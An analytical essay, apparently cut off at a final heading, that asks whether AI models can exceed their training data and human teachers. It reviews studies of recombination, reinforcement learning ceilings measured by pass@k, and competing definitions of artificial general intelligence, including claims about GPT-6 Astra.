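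The chess model trained on players rated up to 1500 may have failed to surpass them because their mistakes were too similar. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated ones. Three datasets are weak evidence for this. It's also possible that a small network that is never shown the board can't play much above 1500.

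A model can avoid a common misconception if the people who hold it rarely write about the subject. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so a model that learns who writes about what will lean towards the lawyer on legal questions. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat two experts by plain imitation only if, on average, the expert who is better on a topic writes more about it. The theorem about chess players doesn't rule this out, because in that theorem every player contributes equally to every position. In simulations where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and the experts stuck to what they knew.

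### Joining skills that people learned apart

Recombination can work even when no one knows the answer, while voting and picking the right specialist both need someone who does. The treasurer's $54 is a small example. The trick about numbers divisible by 9 comes from bookkeeping texts and the codes for the plots come from the garden's notes, but no text had combined them.

Abreu and colleagues also tested this. Suppose one expert knows which country a fictional person comes from, and another knows that country's capital. Neither can name the capital of the person's country. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on each expert's facts, along with up to 80,000 examples that joined two such facts known to a single expert. They then tested whether the model could join facts known to different experts, which none of its training examples did.

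The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. That is modest, since it could recall the separate facts almost perfectly. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples in training, so the model was learning something about how to combine facts. When the researchers let it write down the intermediate step, here the name of the country, accuracy rose above 60%, because it could then answer two familiar questions instead of one unfamiliar one. The model was tiny by the standards of 2026, so its scores don't show the limits of current systems, but they do suggest that recalling facts and combining them are different abilities.

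Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which means acquiring a skill that none of the experts had. Joining facts is much more limited, but it can still achieve a lot because the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 1,000 separate skills has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations would be useless, but nobody could have demonstrated more than a tiny fraction of them.

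### Which mechanisms leave the domain

Deep Blue outplayed its makers at chess but could do nothing else, so beating one's teachers doesn't by itself count against the comparison with instinct. Search and self-play work within the rules people give them. Hassabis makes the same distinction. He regards Move 37 as a glimpse of creativity but thinks true invention would mean inventing a game as deep as Go. Averaging can only produce answers that at least some of the teachers already lean towards. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

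Recombination can take a system beyond a single domain, because the parts can come from different domains. A defender of step 2 can reply that the stock of parts is still fixed. That does limit the system, but much less than instinct limits a bee. Turing's question about the seed planted by teaching applies here, because much original human work also joins things that other people discovered separately.

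Turing compared a stronger kind of originality to a nuclear chain reaction. In a small pile of nuclear fuel, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds resemble the small pile and produce less than one new idea for each they receive, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to develop ideas as those few minds do. AlphaZero comes close within a single game, since each round of self-play produces training data that improves the next. A language model can combine ideas from any field, but the result is lost unless the harness saves it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a broad model something like AlphaZero's cycle, though researchers dispute whether this adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

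## Whether pretraining fixes what a model can do

The technical version of step 2 is that a model can only return what its training data already contained. On this view, later training might change which answers come out most often, but it couldn't add any. Whether this is true depends on what "contained" means. A phone book lists every number it can give you, but a book of arithmetic rules contains the answer to a sum nobody has ever done only in the much looser sense that the answer can be worked out from the rules.

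### The novelty horizon

Three researchers in Kenya have tried to define the limit precisely. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, start from the support of the training data. In mathematics, the support of a distribution is the set of points where it is above zero, so here it is roughly the set of examples in the data and their close neighbours. They then take its convex hull, which is every point one can reach by taking weighted averages of points in the support. A task lies beyond a model's novelty horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

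- It needs an output outside the convex hull.
- It needs causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training don't capture.
- It concerns something that first became available after the training data ended.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose we describe each text by two yes-or-no features: whether it explains the bookkeeping trick about numbers divisible by 9, and whether it is about community gardens. A bookkeeping manual is the point (1, 0), a gardening guide is (0, 1) and most other texts are (0, 0). The convex hull of these points is a triangle. If no training text does both, an answer that uses the trick on a garden's accounts is the point (1, 1), outside the triangle. With any number of yes-or-no features, every combination missing from the data falls outside the hull. On this description, a model leaves the hull whenever it combines two features that no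 training text combines, which models do constantly. Other ways of turning texts into points would give other hulls, and Kimuya and colleagues don't calculate any.

The team asked GPT-5.2 to produce the measurements from a short-circuit test they had run earlier, in which diodes limit the voltage. With the supply set to 2.5 volts, the real circuit settled at about 0.91 volts and 8.5 amps. Given only the nominal voltages and currents, the model wrote a program that produced 2.5 volts and 50 amps, which is about 16 times too much power. Given the full procedure and the parts, its program produced about 0.05 volts and 4.9 amps, with occasional extreme values that the real data lacked. The noise was also wrong, because neighbouring readings from a real sensor tend to resemble each other and the invented ones were almost independent. Asking the model for the numbers directly, without a program,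 also gave bad data.

These failures are real, but they don't show where the horizon is. Kimuya and colleagues argue that the circuit lies beyond it but don't demonstrate this, and one model's failure on one circuit has many possible explanations. An engineer who knew only the nominal voltage and current couldn't have predicted 0.91 volts either. Their most striking evidence is that resistance in the generated data equals voltage divided by current to within 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, whereas the real data is off by about 0.006 ohms. They conclude that the model didn't treat voltage and current as separate noisy measurements. But resistance calculated by dividing voltage by current would match this closely however noisy the measurements were. Kimuya and colleagues don't claim that language models can never generate novel data.

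The condition about time is easier to test, because quiz shows keep airing new questions. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 529,939 clues from 41 seasons of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered 67.0% correctly overall, and 65% of the 8,950 clues that aired after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, got 96% on a sample of 300 clues from the whole run and 95% on 300 from the later period.

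Qwen can't have memorised clues written after its training cutoff, so it isn't just recalling old clues. The evidence about Opus is weaker, because the researchers split the clues at Qwen's cutoff date and didn't check Opus's. More importantly, new clues are usually about old facts. A clue about a Roman emperor may be new in 2025, but the emperor appears throughout the training data. The test shows that models can apply old knowledge to new wording. The strictest version of step 2 rules this out, though a scientist needs to do more than this.

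### Every text has some probability

A more basic objection to drawing the line at the support of the data is that the model's own distribution covers all possible texts, of which the data covers only a tiny part. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero, whether the text is gibberish or a proof that nobody has written. Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, but users can change those settings without retraining the model.

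This doesn't mean models can do everything, since random typing has the same property. What matters is how probable a correct new answer is. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it writes that exact solution about once in 1.4 billion attempts (0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). If the probability per token is 0.99, it succeeds about once in seven or eight attempts. Many wordings of a solution can be correct, so the real chances are better in both cases, but a modest increase in the probability per token can still turn a solution the model would almost never write into one it writes regularly.

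Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

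Two models can rank in opposite orders at small and large k. Suppose model A solves each problem with probability 0.02 per attempt. Model B solves 60% of problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 99.4% |
| Model B | 54% | 60% |

Model A overtakes model B at 46 attempts. Which model is more capable depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. A is far better when there is a reliable checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Otherwise, its user can't tell which five or so of its 256 answers are right.

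### What reinforcement learning did to small models

The best-known evidence for a ceiling set by pretraining is a comparison of this kind. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models won at k = 1, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition-style maths problems, then tested it on 821 others:

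| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

So training nearly tripled the chance of solving a problem on the first try, but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce.

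*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance, with more questions losing a verified solution after training than gaining one. But the pattern isn't universal. On an easier set of 500 problems, the model in the table rose from 96.2% to 97.2% at pass@256 after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4%.

The training method may explain why this happens. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds or 0 if it fails. The method then weights each attempt by (r − r̄)/σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to σ to prevent division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely. If every attempt fails, every weight is zero, and the model gets no reward signal from that problem. With groups of eight, a problem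 that the model solves 2% of the time yields at least one success in 15% of groups, while a problem that it solves once in 10,000 attempts yields one in fewer than one group in a thousand. The model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems it almost never solves, which are the ones that could most extend its abilities.

AlphaZero escaped this trap because someone wins most games of self-play, however badly both sides play. A hard maths problem offers no such guarantee.

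### Right answers for the wrong reasons

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that when k is large, a base model could catch up by lucky guessing, without solving the problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for that competition.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The researchers had another language model grade each solution several times. They also read many solutions themselves and confirmed that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflates ordinary pass@k. The grader was a small model that makes mistakes, so the corrected scores are estimates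 as well.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this, and read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of these 25 problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, after removing problems that were easy to guess and leaving out one ambiguous case. Programming is a better check because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and base models caught up there too.

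Still, it can be hard to decide which solutions are valid. In one base-model answer, which the paper prints as an example of correct reasoning, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. A few lines later it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. A lenient grader might pass this answer because the method is sound, but a strict one wouldn't. Luck is probably part of why the base models catch up, but the programming results make it unlikely to be the only reason.

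### Getting past problems a model never solves

The training may have been too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues left open whether the trained model would eventually beat the base model with much more training. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. In the 2025 ProRL project, Liu, Diao and others found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

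Another option is to give the model help exactly where its own attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this with five open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, in three rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems by difficulty.
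2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, and the model trains on these.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

The trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than the base models on pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, across three sets of maths problems. Plain reinforcement learning lowered the score by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts.

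The trained models must also have failed on 38 cases that their base models had solved, because the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350. For one model, the paper reports 86 problems that the base version never solved, but its published percentages imply 53. Another model, built for reasoning, scored 0% at its first attempt on AIME 2024 before training, which may mean that the test set-up cut its answers short. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

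The base models could probably already solve some of the 226 "never solved" problems occasionally, and training made those successes more frequent. After 256 straight failures, one can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. A problem that a model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts will produce 256 failures in a row 77% of the time.

Even so, a few dozen well-chosen solutions seem to have had a large effect. This fits another of Yue and colleagues' findings, that training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did raise the small model's whole pass@k curve. The new ability came from the teacher, as a defender of step 2 can object, but people also get most of their abilities from teachers, and the result still means that pretraining didn't set the limit.

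Results are less encouraging when a model learns without a teacher. In *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It*, Ono Filho (2026) had a model with 8 billion weights write rules for packing items into as few containers as possible, then trained it on its own best rules. Over three repetitions, the average rule improved by about two percentage points, but none of the 432 valid rules from the final models beat the best standard method for its problem. Training on a random selection of the model's own rules made the average worse, yet 14 of 529 rules beat the best standard method. Selecting the best examples seems to have pulled the model towards a known good answer and away from unusual ones that were occasionally better. The experiment was small, and the 14 rules won by tiny margins.

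### Skills in new combinations

Pass@k treats each problem separately, so it can miss what a model learned from other problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this with a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations that weren't in their training. They remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

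In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers trained models only on chains of three operations, then tested them on unseen chains of two to eight. Models that had only imitated worked examples got rapidly worse as the chains grew, while those that also had reinforcement learning scored about 40 points higher on average. Models that practised whole chains reached 42.6% on new combinations, against 14.8% for those that practised the operations one at a time. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result with ordinary maths. Adding pairs of linked problems to the training raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 40% to 69% on linked sets of three, and that of a model with 30 billion from 58% to 78%.

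Models' ability to combine skills has limits. *OMEGA* (2025) trained a model on separate maths skills until it did well on each, and found that the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, scores stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models combined skills better in a programming task, where they wrote simulations of bouncing objects. After training, they solved 60–70% of problems that merged features they had practised separately, such as a rotating box and a moving one, compared with almost none before. But their scores also stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Merging two pieces of a program may be easier than finding the idea that links two areas of maths.

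These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach something more general than the answers it rewarded. Most of them don't directly refute Yue and colleagues, because they don't report how the base models do with hundreds of attempts. A base model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts still has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In tasks with many steps, the difference between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right with probability 0.02. It completes the task about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the probability to 0.9 per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. Judged by single steps, training added nothing, because the base model could already do every one, but the model can now complete a task it effectively couldn't before. The view that training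 added nothing holds up only where a checker can confirm each step separately, because then the base model could also complete the task, with about 50 attempts per step.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest models that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights, and Cai and colleagues used models a quarter of that size. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial systems, because it requires both the base model and the finished one, and developers rarely release the base model.

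A model of any size that learns this way learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. But a stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so it can learn from harder ones. Leading developers can also run far more attempts per problem, and can add solutions by people or other models where all the attempts fail. Most of the small models answered in one go, whereas a current agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of repeated interaction as one way past the limit they found. The ceiling they measured is therefore probably lower than any ceiling that leading systems may face. The recent proofs of long-open problems are also evidence against a strict ceiling, though they don't show which stage of training made them possible.

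Even if the result held at the frontier, it would support step 2 less than it seems to. The base model in the first experiment solved 10% of its test problems on the first attempt and 69% within 256 attempts. A limit of 69% leaves a lot of room to improve on 10%, and the limit rises whenever developers pretrain a better base model. A defender of step 2 who wanted to establish a limit like the beaver's would have to show that some kinds of problem stay out of reach however good the base model gets. The near-zero scores on new strategies are the best evidence for that so far, but they come from small models trained in 2025.

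## What counts as general intelligence

If some kinds of problem stay out of reach however good the base model gets, that would show that current systems lack general intelligence only if general intelligence requires solving such problems. Step 4 of the argument includes a requirement of this kind, which is that a generally intelligent system must be able to extend its own thinking. But researchers disagree about what general intelligence is, and most of their definitions don't include this requirement.

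### Counting tasks

The simplest definitions of general intelligence are based on what a system can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by breadth, with one grade for those that can operate successfully in most human cognitive domains. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead uses economic value, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

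Legg and Marcus Hutter took breadth to its limit in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent π can expect to earn there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this score to define progress in AI. But the score has no threshold for AGI, and nobody can calculate it exactly, because no procedure can find K for every environment.

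If general intelligence requires only breadth, step 4 is false, because a creature born with every skill on the list would qualify even if it could never learn another.

### Adding a level

A system can attempt almost everything and do most of it badly. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, therefore rate general systems by how well they do most cognitive tasks:

| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
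|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they judge its English prose against that of fluent, literate adults. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging overall, although these were already Competent at short essays and simple code. They think "Competent AGI" best fits what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They rated Deep Blue as Exceptional, but only as a narrow system.

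Morris and colleagues don't say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people aren't good at everything either. Critics can refute a claim that a system has reached some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, so Morris and colleagues want a benchmark that testers keep adding to. Google DeepMind followed up in 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides human cognition into the abilities that an AGI should match.

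Unlike a pure count of tasks, this definition requires a system to learn new skills, because developers can't prepare it in advance for everything people will want from it. Morris and colleagues conclude from this that machines have to learn, whereas Descartes used much the same reasoning to conclude that they would fail.

### Matching a person's abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

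| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

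GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and maths, but only 28 of the other 70. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later unprompted.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that retained nothing could still score points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that it should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't call it that either, because a system without memory can't score above 90%. But the objection is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of how far a system is from AGI. A system at 90% might need only one easy fix, or it might lack something that nobody knows how to build.

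*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-part structure with stopping a system from passing on a few favourable subjects, but notes that covering many domains isn't the same as coping with unfamiliar conditions. In people the two tend to go together, so we assume that someone who passes a law exam can also handle related questions that weren't on it. That assumption may fail for a model that developers have tuned to the exam.

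### Measuring how fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) rejected skill as a measure of intelligence altogether. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide to the tests that grew out of his work, explains why: with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were to anticipate. In slightly simplified notation:

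I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach on a task, and ω is how much we value success at it.
- The sum runs over the possible courses of training that would get the system to that level, and p is the probability of each.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's starting state accounts for. It is zero if the exam only repeats the practice questions.
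- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant information that training offered and the system didn't already have.

Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level. Both start with P = 0.1, the task has GD = 0.5, and we set θ and ω to 1. Each trial offers new information equal to 4% of the solution. The first system learns the task in 10 trials, so E is 0.4 and its score is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 10,000 trials because it forgets nearly everything, which makes the same information new to it each time. Its E is 400 and its score is 0.5/400.1, or about 0.00125. The two systems would get the same result on an ordinary test, but the first scores about 800 times higher on Chollet's measure.

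A third system, whose makers wrote the entire solution into it, would need no trials. It would score zero, because GD is zero when nothing remains to work out. This result is sensible, because storing answers, as a phone book stores numbers, is not in itself a sign of intelligence.

Chollet measures these shares by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for producing scores. It also leaves open the hard question of how to count a language model's pretraining. A model can learn the garden treasurer's plot codes from one page of notes, but only after pretraining on trillions of words. If those words count as prior knowledge, the penalty is limited because P can't exceed 1, but there is no such limit if they count as experience. The choice depends on whether pretraining is more like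 evolution or school, and people disagree about that. The ARC tests avoid this problem by using puzzles that need only the basic concepts children acquire very early, so reading should help little.

ARC Prize uses this measure to define AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all of intelligence. A retired engineer may learn new skills slowly and still solve problems that her quick young colleagues can't. She would rank below them on Chollet's measure, though most people wouldn't consider her less intelligent.

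### The claim that AGI is already here

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the important parts of AGI had arrived. They pointed out that earlier systems did only the tasks their engineers had planned for. Language models could handle a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and could learn a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put particular weight on this last ability because it extends a model's range beyond its training data to anything a user can describe.

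Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run programs of any kind. Later computers were much better, but people still regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Morris and colleagues reply that generality without reliable performance isn't enough. Another weakness of the comparison is that a general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and memory, which sharply separates it from a special-purpose machine, but nobody has found a similar line for intelligence. Even with unlimited time, a chatbot of 2023 would have failed at many tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that neural networks can in principle approximate any computable function, but this only means that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

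Their claim was also narrower than their title. It covered tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in language, and that have measurable results. This leaves out work that depends on judgement, where METR found models weaker.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics at its San Diego campus have since made the same case in a comment article invited by *Nature* in 2026. The most prominent claim came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

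Greg Brockman didn't tie his claim that AGI has arrived to a test. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is vaguer than the wording in its charter. Brockman said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to reporting from *The New Stack* quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The term once had a contractual role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer does. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The announcement is poor evidence that AGI has arrived, and the case for it has to rest on what Astra can do.

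Two weeks later, Musser asked several researchers about this for the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas said that we got AGI "when we started to have language". He thinks predicting text is special because doing it well requires broad knowledge of the world. In humans, language is separable from other abilities, and people who lose it through brain damage can still do maths or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. He also treats generality as independent of level of ability, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and an early language model general but barely articulate.

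Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing only what Goertzel can do isn't evidence against AGI, since a person with the same range of abilities would still be generally intelligent. The lack of a creative spark is much closer to step 4, but testing for it would require a way to distinguish a creative spark from ordinary competence.

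Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to learn from the whole internet. This resembles Chollet's view, but Bach's standard is stricter. He wants a system that is more compact than a person, has read far less and learns much better. No human meets that standard, so it can't be a requirement for intelligence as general as ours.

### Whether anyone is general

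Some critics reject the idea of general intelligence. In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that no mind can be best on all of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns. In his view, the human mind is a specialised bundle of abilities that evolved to keep our species alive. He expects machines to be specialised too, because a tool that does everything can't do each job as well as a tool built for it.

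Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, take a similar view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say we think Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only because we compare him with other humans. Programs that play far better aren't hard to write, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess on any objective scale. In their view, we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

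Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Imagine a task that consists of giving the right yes-or-no answer for every possible set of replies to 60 yes-or-no questions. There are 2⁶⁰ such sets, so writing down the answers for a typical task of this kind takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ bits, roughly 300 times as many as the wiring diagram of a human brain needs on Zador's figures. No person could learn more than a tiny fraction of these tasks, but nearly all of them are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. The tasks that people care about have structure,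 and a mind that is good at finding structure can be useful across an enormous range of them.

The same consideration weakens another of their arguments, which uses the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem shows that no learning method is best on every problem, but it gives patternless problems as much weight as any others. Their point about limited resources is better. A specialist should often beat a system that has to spread the same capacity over many tasks. How much this matters is an empirical question, and the record is mixed. AlphaFold, built only to predict the shapes of proteins, was a major advance in its field, but Fried reports that Astra, a general-purpose model, helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

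Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They leave "useful" undefined, so their proposal has some of the vagueness they criticise in others.

If they are right about humans, the argument from instinct has a problem, because steps 3 and 4 treat human thought as the model for general intelligence and as having no limit that one could state in advance. A brain with finite memory has limits. Only Bostrom and Yudkowsky's more modest comparison with other animals avoids this criticism.

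### One model under each definition

According to Fried, Astra can use ordinary software to lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return. It also set records on several scientific and medical tests. The table applies each definition to Astra.

| Definition of AGI | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? | What learning does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent at nearly any measurable language task (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, as did weaker models in 2023 | Learning from the prompt |
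| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | None |
| At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Arguable: strong on checkable work, less clear on judgement and learning | Learning new skills |
| Matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, if it still stores no lasting memories | Storing new information |
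| Learns as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Depends on the tasks and on how one counts pretraining | Learning new skills from little experience |
| Can adapt to exceed humans at any human task (Goldfeder and colleagues) | No | Learning new skills quickly |

The answers in this table can differ between "yes" and "no" even when people agree on every fact about Astra. The disagreement over memory could even depend on what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term storage, but an agent whose harness saves notes does keep information from one conversation to the next. Reynolds calls this faking persistence, though it might be good enough for the treasurer.

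### What step 4 would need

None of these definitions requires self-extension in step 4's sense, where a thinker builds on its own additions. Most require a system to learn, but several don't require it to retain what it learns from one task to the next. Chollet's formula, for instance, assesses each task from the same starting state, so a system could get an excellent score even if someone wiped its memory after every task. ARC Prize describes the ability to acquire skills as a prerequisite for open-ended innovation, which implies that innovation takes something more.

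A defender of step 4 could say that humans invent concepts, so any definition that covers everything humans can do must include it, though a system could skip it under a definition that covers only most tasks. But the answer also depends on which humans the system is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose one well-educated adult rather than the combined achievements of all such adults. Few adults have ever invented a concept that others went on to use, and it took many people over many generations to get from the first numerals to algebra. Individuals do extend their own thinking more modestly, as when a cook learns to make stock and later invents a sauce that depends on it. Step 4 is fairly easy to meet if it requires only that, but if it requires something like the invention of algebra, the fair comparison is between humanity and a large population of AI agents that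 can read each other's work.

Step 4 is therefore a proposal about how to use the word "general", and people can reasonably reject it. Its best support is that nobody can foresee every task, which is the practical reason Morris and colleagues give for requiring learning at all. How much self-extension a system needs depends on how long it has to work without its developers' help. For an afternoon's work, a fixed set of skills and a good prompt may be enough. Over several years in a changing job, a system that can't build on what it learned will fall behind a person who can, unless its developers keep retraining it.

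## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

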